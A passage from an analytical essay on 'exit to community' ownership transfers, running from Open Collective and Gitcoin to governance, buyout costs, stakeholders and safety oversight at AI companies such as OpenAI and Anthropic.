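3. The company kept the brand and most of its cash, and its co-founder Xavier Damman returned to try a new version of the idea.

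The investors were never bought out and kept their shares in a company that no longer had its main product. Nickolls and Wray put the investors' combined stake at more than half, although the company had called them minority owners in 2021. The investors apparently did not fight the change. Wray said that they had never counted on a unicorn, that they "were kind of just told", and that the loss of revenue had left everyone little choice. This fits Schneider's advice to start with "zombies", whose investors have little left to protect.

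Open Collective's transfer relied on its founders forgoing a reasonable return. MEDLab's primer warns communities against such "self-sacrificing founders," because others will then be expected to do the same. Nickolls later thought the company should have shared more of its success with its staff and the hosts while business was good.

Five hosts now govern the nonprofit. A proposal needs the consent of at least half of them. A single objection sends it back for revision, and the hosts vote only as a last resort. Open Source Collective contributes most of the money, but the rules prevent it from outvoting all the others. Its influence is probably larger than its vote, since the platform would be in serious trouble if Open Source Collective left. The thousands of groups that raise money on the platform have a say only through their hosts.

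The nonprofit has kept the service running with a somewhat smaller team. In the announcement of a March 2026 talk, Wray (2026) wrote in *Governance & Community* that the nonprofit was still "grappling" to become financially sustainable.

### Gitcoin and Schneider's objection to crypto exits

In 2021, Gitcoin, a platform for funding open-source software, created tokens that let holders vote on its affairs and gave some of them to people who had used the platform. Schneider, who held some, told Robey that he admired how Gitcoin had put "public goods" at the center of the launch. He added that its organizers had wanted to do much more than they could.

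Schneider still disliked how crypto projects used his term, and did not want it applied to every token launch or "airdrop" (a free handout of tokens). He sees a community as partly a commons, which people share because they value it for its own sake, and he thinks the common good has to count for more than "individuals making money in relative unison". He was more hopeful about ETHDenver, a Colorado conference that had issued tokens within a legal cooperative.

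The flow of money in a typical token launch supports his objection. The organizers create tokens at almost no cost, give some to users, and keep others for themselves and their investors. The investors get their money when later buyers pay for those tokens, much as in an IPO, and those buyers bear the loss if the price falls. A user who receives a few tokens and sells them the next day gains some money but no lasting influence.

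By 2024, Schneider had become more pessimistic. He wrote that E2C had taken hold in crypto more than anywhere else. Crypto projects didn't need a buyout to become community-owned, but he wrote that venture capital still flooded into any project that started to succeed, and its investors then set the direction.

### Will anyone finance it?

The 2020 primer profiles fifteen organizations. Seven of them advise, fund or study other people's businesses. Another seven hoped to transfer something of their own:

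- 2SWIM, a messaging app
- Cambiatus, a platform for community currencies
- Connected Us, which planned wireless networks for Baltimore neighborhoods
- the COOK Alliance, a coalition of home cooks
- The Guild, a property and training company
- Krak, a skateboarding app
- Ocean Editors, an editing service for scientists

None of the seven had completed a transfer when the primer came out, and none are among the examples in Schneider's 2024 retrospective. The fifteenth, Zebras Unite, became a cooperative, and Lenhard, in *Zepeda, Scholz*, still described it as "cooperatively owned" in 2021. But it chose that form in its early days, so it had no investors to buy out.

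Several of the seven founders said money was the obstacle. Krak needed new capital because it was changing its business model and ownership at the same time. Possible funders of Connected Us could not see how they would get their money back.

The COOK Alliance gave the most detailed account. Its team had run Josephine, an online marketplace where thousands of cooks sold meals to their neighbors, and then helped pass two California laws legalizing such sales. In late 2019, it asked investors and philanthropists about a new platform that would be a nonprofit or a cooperative. Most philanthropists and investors who accept capped returns thought a marketplace in a new industry was too risky. Venture investors weren't interested in a company with no prospect of a very profitable exit.

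Both refusals make financial sense. Suppose a fund invests $1 million in each of ten such platforms and agrees to take no more than three times its money from each. If the failures return nothing, four of the ten have to reach the cap before the fund gets its $10 million back. That is at least twice the share of big successes that venture funds count on, and a platform in a newly legal industry could hardly promise better odds than usual.

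The team then proposed a hybrid, in which an ordinary technology company would run the marketplace and a cooperative of cooks would gradually buy a controlling stake in the company. Investors and philanthropists both liked the idea, which counts in its favor, but it mostly postpones the question of payment, because the cooks would still have to find the money for the shares.

Some companies can find financing for E2C. Organically Grown found lenders, but it had decades of sales and a purpose that the lenders shared. A young company in an untested market is much less likely to find financing, and Meetup's case suggests that even a mature company with paying users can fail to get it.

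Schneider replies that public policy should supply the missing capital. His best precedent is the Rural Electrification Act of 1936, which led to government loans for electricity cooperatives. He points out that the program made money for the government and that such cooperatives now run nuclear power plants and provide high-speed internet. A public lender would take on more risk with a social network than with an electricity cooperative, because the network's users can leave quickly. An electricity cooperative's customers can rarely switch suppliers, and it can offer its lines and plants as security.

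He also blames a shortage of capital for the loss of established community-owned companies, such as New Belgium Brewing and Mountain Equipment Co-op. That may be partly right, but he acknowledges in the primer he co-wrote that many cooperatives and employee-owned businesses have sold to private buyers for a large payout to members. Members may vote for a sale simply because they want the money. Cheaper loans would not change their minds, but putting the shares in a trust that cannot sell them would prevent the sale.

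### What research on employee ownership can tell us

There are too few user-owned platforms for a useful statistical comparison, so advocates often look to research on employee ownership. The main summary of that research is a 2016 meta-analysis by Ernest O'Boyle, Pankaj Patel and Erik Gonzalez-Mulé, *Employee ownership and firm performance*. They pooled 102 samples covering 56,984 firms and found an average correlation of 0.04 between employee ownership and performance, which is statistically significant but very small. If half of all firms had employee ownership, a correlation of that size would put about 52 percent of those firms in the better-performing half, compared with 48 percent of the others.

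This is good evidence that sharing ownership with employees doesn't usually ruin a company. It is weaker evidence that employee ownership improves performance, since successful firms may be more willing or able to share their stock.

It is even weaker evidence about users. An employee who owns shares may work harder, stay longer or report a colleague's waste, and the shares may be a large part of that person's savings. Someone who opens an app twice a week does none of the company's work and has little money at stake. Moderators and full-time drivers are closer to employees, so the findings may carry over to them in part. Many employee-owners also lack the control that E2C is supposed to give the community. According to the primer, firms built to meet their members' needs can also stagnate after a generation or two. A study of E2C would have to follow user-owned companies long enough to see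 whether they stagnate.

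## Applying the idea to AI companies

In *Two popes, two industrial revolutions* (2026), an essay on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical about AI, Schneider argues that governments could encourage better ownership designs or "outright require them for high-risk industries like AI". He doesn't say which design he would require, and he does not appear to have proposed an exit to community for any named AI company.

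His examples in that essay are mostly cooperatives. Land O'Lakes, a large US farmers' cooperative, offers AI tools that analyze data its members own together. Research institutions co-own Transkribus, which transcribes historical texts. Some developers of Apertus, a Swiss public model, have started a cooperative that lets users co-own their interface to the model. None of these was an investor-owned startup that passed to its users, so they show that cooperatives can run AI services but provide little evidence about E2C.

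Schneider also edited Metagov's *Collective Governance for AI*, a guide that MEDLab's newsletter announced in January 2026. Its many suggestions include organizing worker governance and ownership of AI labs. An early draft claimed that this "could help ensure" that ethics came before profit. A revision called this a "hope", which is closer to what the evidence supports.

### The "Shared Code" proposal

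Schneider comes closest to applying E2C to AI in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, which he wrote with Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein of that organization. The note addresses companies that train and deploy the most advanced models, naming OpenAI and Anthropic, and draws many of its recommendations from the E2C framework. It is undated but probably from 2024, since it lists *Governable Spaces* as Schneider's latest book, and NCBA CLUSA's *Nathan Schneider explores the intersection of co-ops and AI* lists another from October of that year.

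Most of the recommendations would give people a voice without any ownership:

- Worker committees would have a say in decisions that managers usually make alone, or workers would get seats on the board, as in Germany.
- A stakeholder council of experts and members of the public would rotate its membership and take the most divisive questions. It could hold a board seat or work under contract, like Meta's Oversight Board, and its decisions might or might not bind the company.
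- Evaluation juries of specialists would score how serious a model's test results are when it is unclear whether the model has crossed a line.

The biotech firm Ginkgo Bioworks gave employees shares with ten votes each when it went public in 2021, and Schneider, Siddarth and Stein expected employees to gain control of its board over time. The three also suggest placing an AI company under a perpetual purpose trust and letting cooperatives own infrastructure that several companies share. An outside organization could hold a "golden share", which lets it block specific violations of the company's mission but gives it no large claim on profits.

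Only the trust would transfer a whole company away from investors. The trust's purpose might include profit-sharing and board seats for employees. None of the recommendations would give users shares in an AI company.

The three writers acknowledge some drawbacks. A trust usually can't raise money until the company has positive cash flow, which most leading AI labs lacked, and a trust set up late has to contend with powerful stakeholders. They note that Etsy gave up its public-benefit plans under investor pressure. Visa is a weaker example of shared infrastructure than they suggest. It began as a cooperative of the banks that used its payment network but later moved to investor ownership, the outcome E2C is supposed to prevent.

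### How OpenAI and Anthropic are governed

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that the nonprofit that used to control OpenAI directly, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors, and that the Foundation's safety committee can veto safety decisions. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they largely supervise themselves, and neither staff nor users elect them.

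Microsoft held 27 percent of OpenAI in early 2026, according to AllMind's news digest *What to Expect from Two of the Biggest IPOs of 2026*, but later funding has probably reduced that share. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out going public that year, according to FutureSearch's *Anthropic and OpenAI IPO Dates and Valuations* (2026).

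Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, listed its shares on November 19, 2026. Its IPO raised $81.3 billion, more than any before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Among its suppliers, Google bought about $10 billion in shares and Broadcom about $1 billion, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of its IPO shares for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Some Claude users therefore probably own part of the company now, but they had to buy their shares and have little power. The seven co-founders control Founder LLC, whose single special share carries 50.1 percent of the votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

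In an interview with Griffin in *Airbnb, Uber, & Meetup wanted better exit options*, Schneider recalled that Uber and Airbnb had asked the SEC to let them grant shares to users before they went public, as companies do for employees. He called that request "really modest" and said that shared ownership should start with letting stakeholders elect the board.

### Anthropic's trust and an elected one

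The Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, has the power to choose most of Anthropic's directors, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The trust's five trustees have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, and they hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove directors. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it designed the arrangement to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company.

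Under the original terms of Anthropic's trust, sitting trustees elect their successors, and they look for expertise. When Anthropic announced a new trustee, for example, the trust's chair praised the appointee's background in law, governance and international affairs. In the trust that Mannan and Schneider designed for CoSocial, users and staff would elect the members instead.

| | Anthropic's trust | CoSocial's trust |
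|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its leaders | Sitting trustees | Users, staff, founders and, at first, investors |
| Board seats it fills | A majority | Two of seven at first, later all seven |
| Shares it owns | A special class for electing directors | Eventually all of them |
| Who can enforce it in court | The company and some large stockholders | An enforcer whom the elected committee can dismiss |
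| Who can override it | A supermajority of stockholders, under the 2023 rules | No outside shareholders once the buyout is complete |

Expert trustees may well judge the dangers of a new model better than delegates elected by users. The weakness of Anthropic's trust is that the public it is meant to protect cannot remove a trustee or go to court. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that the enforcement rule gives the right to sue to the company and to stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, who are the parties the trustees are supposed to restrain.

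A supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, though the size of the supermajority required grows over time. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this power as a failsafe that protects stockholders.

The IPO may have changed who can end the trust in practice. If the supermajority rule still applies and the founders' special share counts toward it, the other stockholders have at most 49.9 percent of the votes, so the founders can veto the trust's removal. The trust would then depend more on the people who run the company and less on Wall Street.

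### Can investors defeat a mission trust?

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School examined such arrangements in a 2026 paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. They argue that "mission guardians", people with the power to override investors to pursue a social aim, can harm investors and also defeat that aim.

Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it accepted an independent board that chose its own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, that board decided not to renew the license of the brand's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. The next year, Unilever overrode the board and gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later spun off its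 ice cream business.

Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's trust is a better design because investors can abolish it. He expects trustees who know this to push the company in their preferred direction but back off when investors strongly object. He also said the trust is untested. He spoke before Anthropic published the terms of its IPO.

The trust can probably win small disputes with investors. But investors are most likely to use their power when safety would cost them the most money, which is when the public most needs the trust to resist them.

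Gioino reports that only three companies, including OpenAI, have ever had guardians of this kind, which is too few to establish a general rule. European companies such as Novo Nordisk, which Schneider, Siddarth and Stein cite, have done well for decades under foundation control. But Novo Nordisk's foundation owns a large part of the company and loses money when the company does, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no such stake.

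Electing the trustees would not remove the danger, since investors could still resist an elected committee that cost them money. The CoSocial design avoids this conflict because the trust eventually buys the investors out, but buying out an AI company's investors would be enormously expensive.

### The price

FutureSearch reports that OpenAI's latest funding round valued the company at $1.25 trillion. PitchBook (2026) estimated that OpenAI had roughly 900 million weekly users in July. Buying the whole company at that valuation would cost about $1,390 per weekly user. If only one in fifty of those users paid, each would have to pay about $69,000. Buying all of CoSocial at its last valuation would have cost $10 per monthly user.

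Borrowing doesn't help, because the annual payments would exceed either company's revenue. On the terms used for CoSocial, a ten-year loan at 8 percent interest, OpenAI would have to repay about $186 billion a year, more than seven times the $25 billion in annual revenue that PitchBook estimated. At Anthropic's market value of $1.09 trillion on November 24, its payments would be about $162 billion a year. That is more than twice its annual revenue of $67 billion, projected from third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion.

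The new owners would also have to keep paying for computing power. Lenders refused to finance a user buyout of Meetup, which already had paying members and a low price, so they would be unlikely to finance a buyout of an AI company.

The best reply is that control can change hands without a buyout. Anthropic's founders hold a single share that carries a majority of the votes. They could have put a share like that in a trust that staff and users elect, while investors kept their claim on the profits. Nobody would have had to raise a trillion dollars to buy the company, but the founders would have had to give up power and investors would have had to trust an unfamiliar body.

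It would also have given the community votes but no profits, and investors a reason to fight it, which is the arrangement Fried and Reiter warn about. Still, it is the only version of E2C that a company of this size could plausibly afford. The time to set it up is before the company sells shares to the public, and OpenAI still can.

### The members

AI companies depend on or affect more kinds of people than CoSocial does. Their staff build the models and their users pay for them. Writers, artists and programmers produced much of the training data, which companies often used without asking them. Other people may lose their jobs to AI without using it, and a serious accident or attack could harm anyone.

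The two definitions of community from earlier in the E2C literature give very different results for AI companies. The primer's two-step test is to list everyone a company affects and then identify the most vulnerable. This would include a translator who lost work to a chatbot. Mannan's definition would exclude her unless she used the product and contributed labor to it. It would also exclude an illustrator whose pictures trained a model that he refuses to use.

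Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) describes workers whose jobs are at risk as quite possibly the largest group of stakeholders. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) counts all of humanity as stakeholders. It supports collective ownership of AI labs but argues that having so many stakeholders is a strong reason for national or international control.

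These groups want different things. Users generally want cheap and capable models, illustrators want to be paid, and the translator may want companies to release new models more slowly. If everyone had one vote, 900 million users could outvote any smaller group.

An AI company could give different groups different rights. Staff and users could elect some directors, people who supplied data could receive a share of revenue, and a jury drawn by lot from the general public could fill other board seats. The jury would represent people who have no dealings with the company, without requiring it to enroll everyone in the world as a member. Dividing the seats among staff, users and the jury would be as hard as on any other platform.

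Membership is much easier to define for smaller systems, such as one owned by a farmers' cooperative or a group of archives. But such groups often rely on models that somebody else trained, so owning the service gives them little control over frontier AI companies.

### Safety

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took him back. The directors who had focused on safety then lost their seats. Fried concludes that their attempt to make OpenAI safer probably made it less safe.

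The staff had no formal vote. If they had elected the board, they could have reversed its decision even faster. Their behavior shows that workers can side with management against the people who are supposed to check it. It doesn't prove that they cared little about safety, because the board had explained itself poorly and many may have doubted its competence. Schneider, Siddarth and Stein acknowledge that employees may not act in the public interest when a few of them stand to become very rich. Giving those employees shares with ten votes each could make this problem worse.

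Workers do sometimes organize for reasons other than money. In May 2026, Google DeepMind's UK employees voted to unionize, and Lovely notes that higher pay was not their aim. Employees also see problems that outside directors miss, so giving them protected ways to raise concerns and a few board seats would be useful even if they never held a majority.

The strongest reply on safety is that a board elected by staff, users and a public jury would have found it easier to defend an unpopular decision than OpenAI's 2023 board did. That board had the legal power to fire Altman, but it failed because it had almost no support among the people it needed to keep the company running. A separate body with no financial stake could also hold a golden share and use it only to stop a dangerous release. This combination seems better than relying on workers or trustees alone, but no leading AI company has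 tried it, and the golden share would not stop staff from walking out.

### Nationalization and shared equity

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders prefer public ownership. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they propose that the government take over both companies if investors lose faith in them. Public laboratories would develop the models, and local or regional bodies would run the data centers much like water or power utilities. Schneier and Sanders oppose generous payouts to investors and executives, whereas Schneider wants founders and investors to receive a fair return.

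Waiting for a collapse would solve the price problem, much as Schneider's advice to start with "zombies" does for ordinary startups. But Anthropic has not collapsed, and its market value in late November was about the same as its IPO valuation. A government could also abuse its control of powerful AI. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) raises this concern about Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to move half the equity of US AI companies into a public fund. The article recommends purpose trusts instead, so that different organizations could pursue different aims. This proposal is close to E2C, but it starts from the purposes AI should serve rather than from the people who depend on a particular company.

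RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) proposes dividing ownership by the kind of claim people have. People whose work trains a model would receive "data equity". They would bargain as a group, under an exception to antitrust law, and take disputes to binding arbitration. The data mixture used in training would help determine how payments are split among kinds of contributors. An internal Anthropic memo suggested something similar in 2021, but no AI company has done it. Data equity would answer the illustrator's claim better than E2C does, since he could receive a stake without using the product.

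RadicalxChange suggests "partial common ownership" for the public at large. An AI company would name a price for its most capable model, pay a yearly fee based on that price and have to sell the model to any buyer who offered it. With a fee of 5 percent, a company that valued its model at $100 billion would pay $5 billion a year. If it claimed the model was worth only $20 billion, it would pay $1 billion but risk having to sell the model for a fifth of its value. In one version, a public trust would own the model permanently and license it to approved operators on similar terms. RadicalxChange concedes that the operator willing to pay the most may be the one that exploits the model most aggressively, so the government would first have to limit how the model could be used.

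RadicalxChange also opposes giving shares directly to individuals. After Russia did this with state companies in the 1990s, well-connected buyers quickly bought up the shares. Mannan and Schneider's tokenized shares could be bought up the same way. Participants in the discussion behind the RadicalxChange essay also worried that people who are paid to own AI may stop objecting to how companies use it. Users who received a dividend from an AI company would have the same reason not to object.
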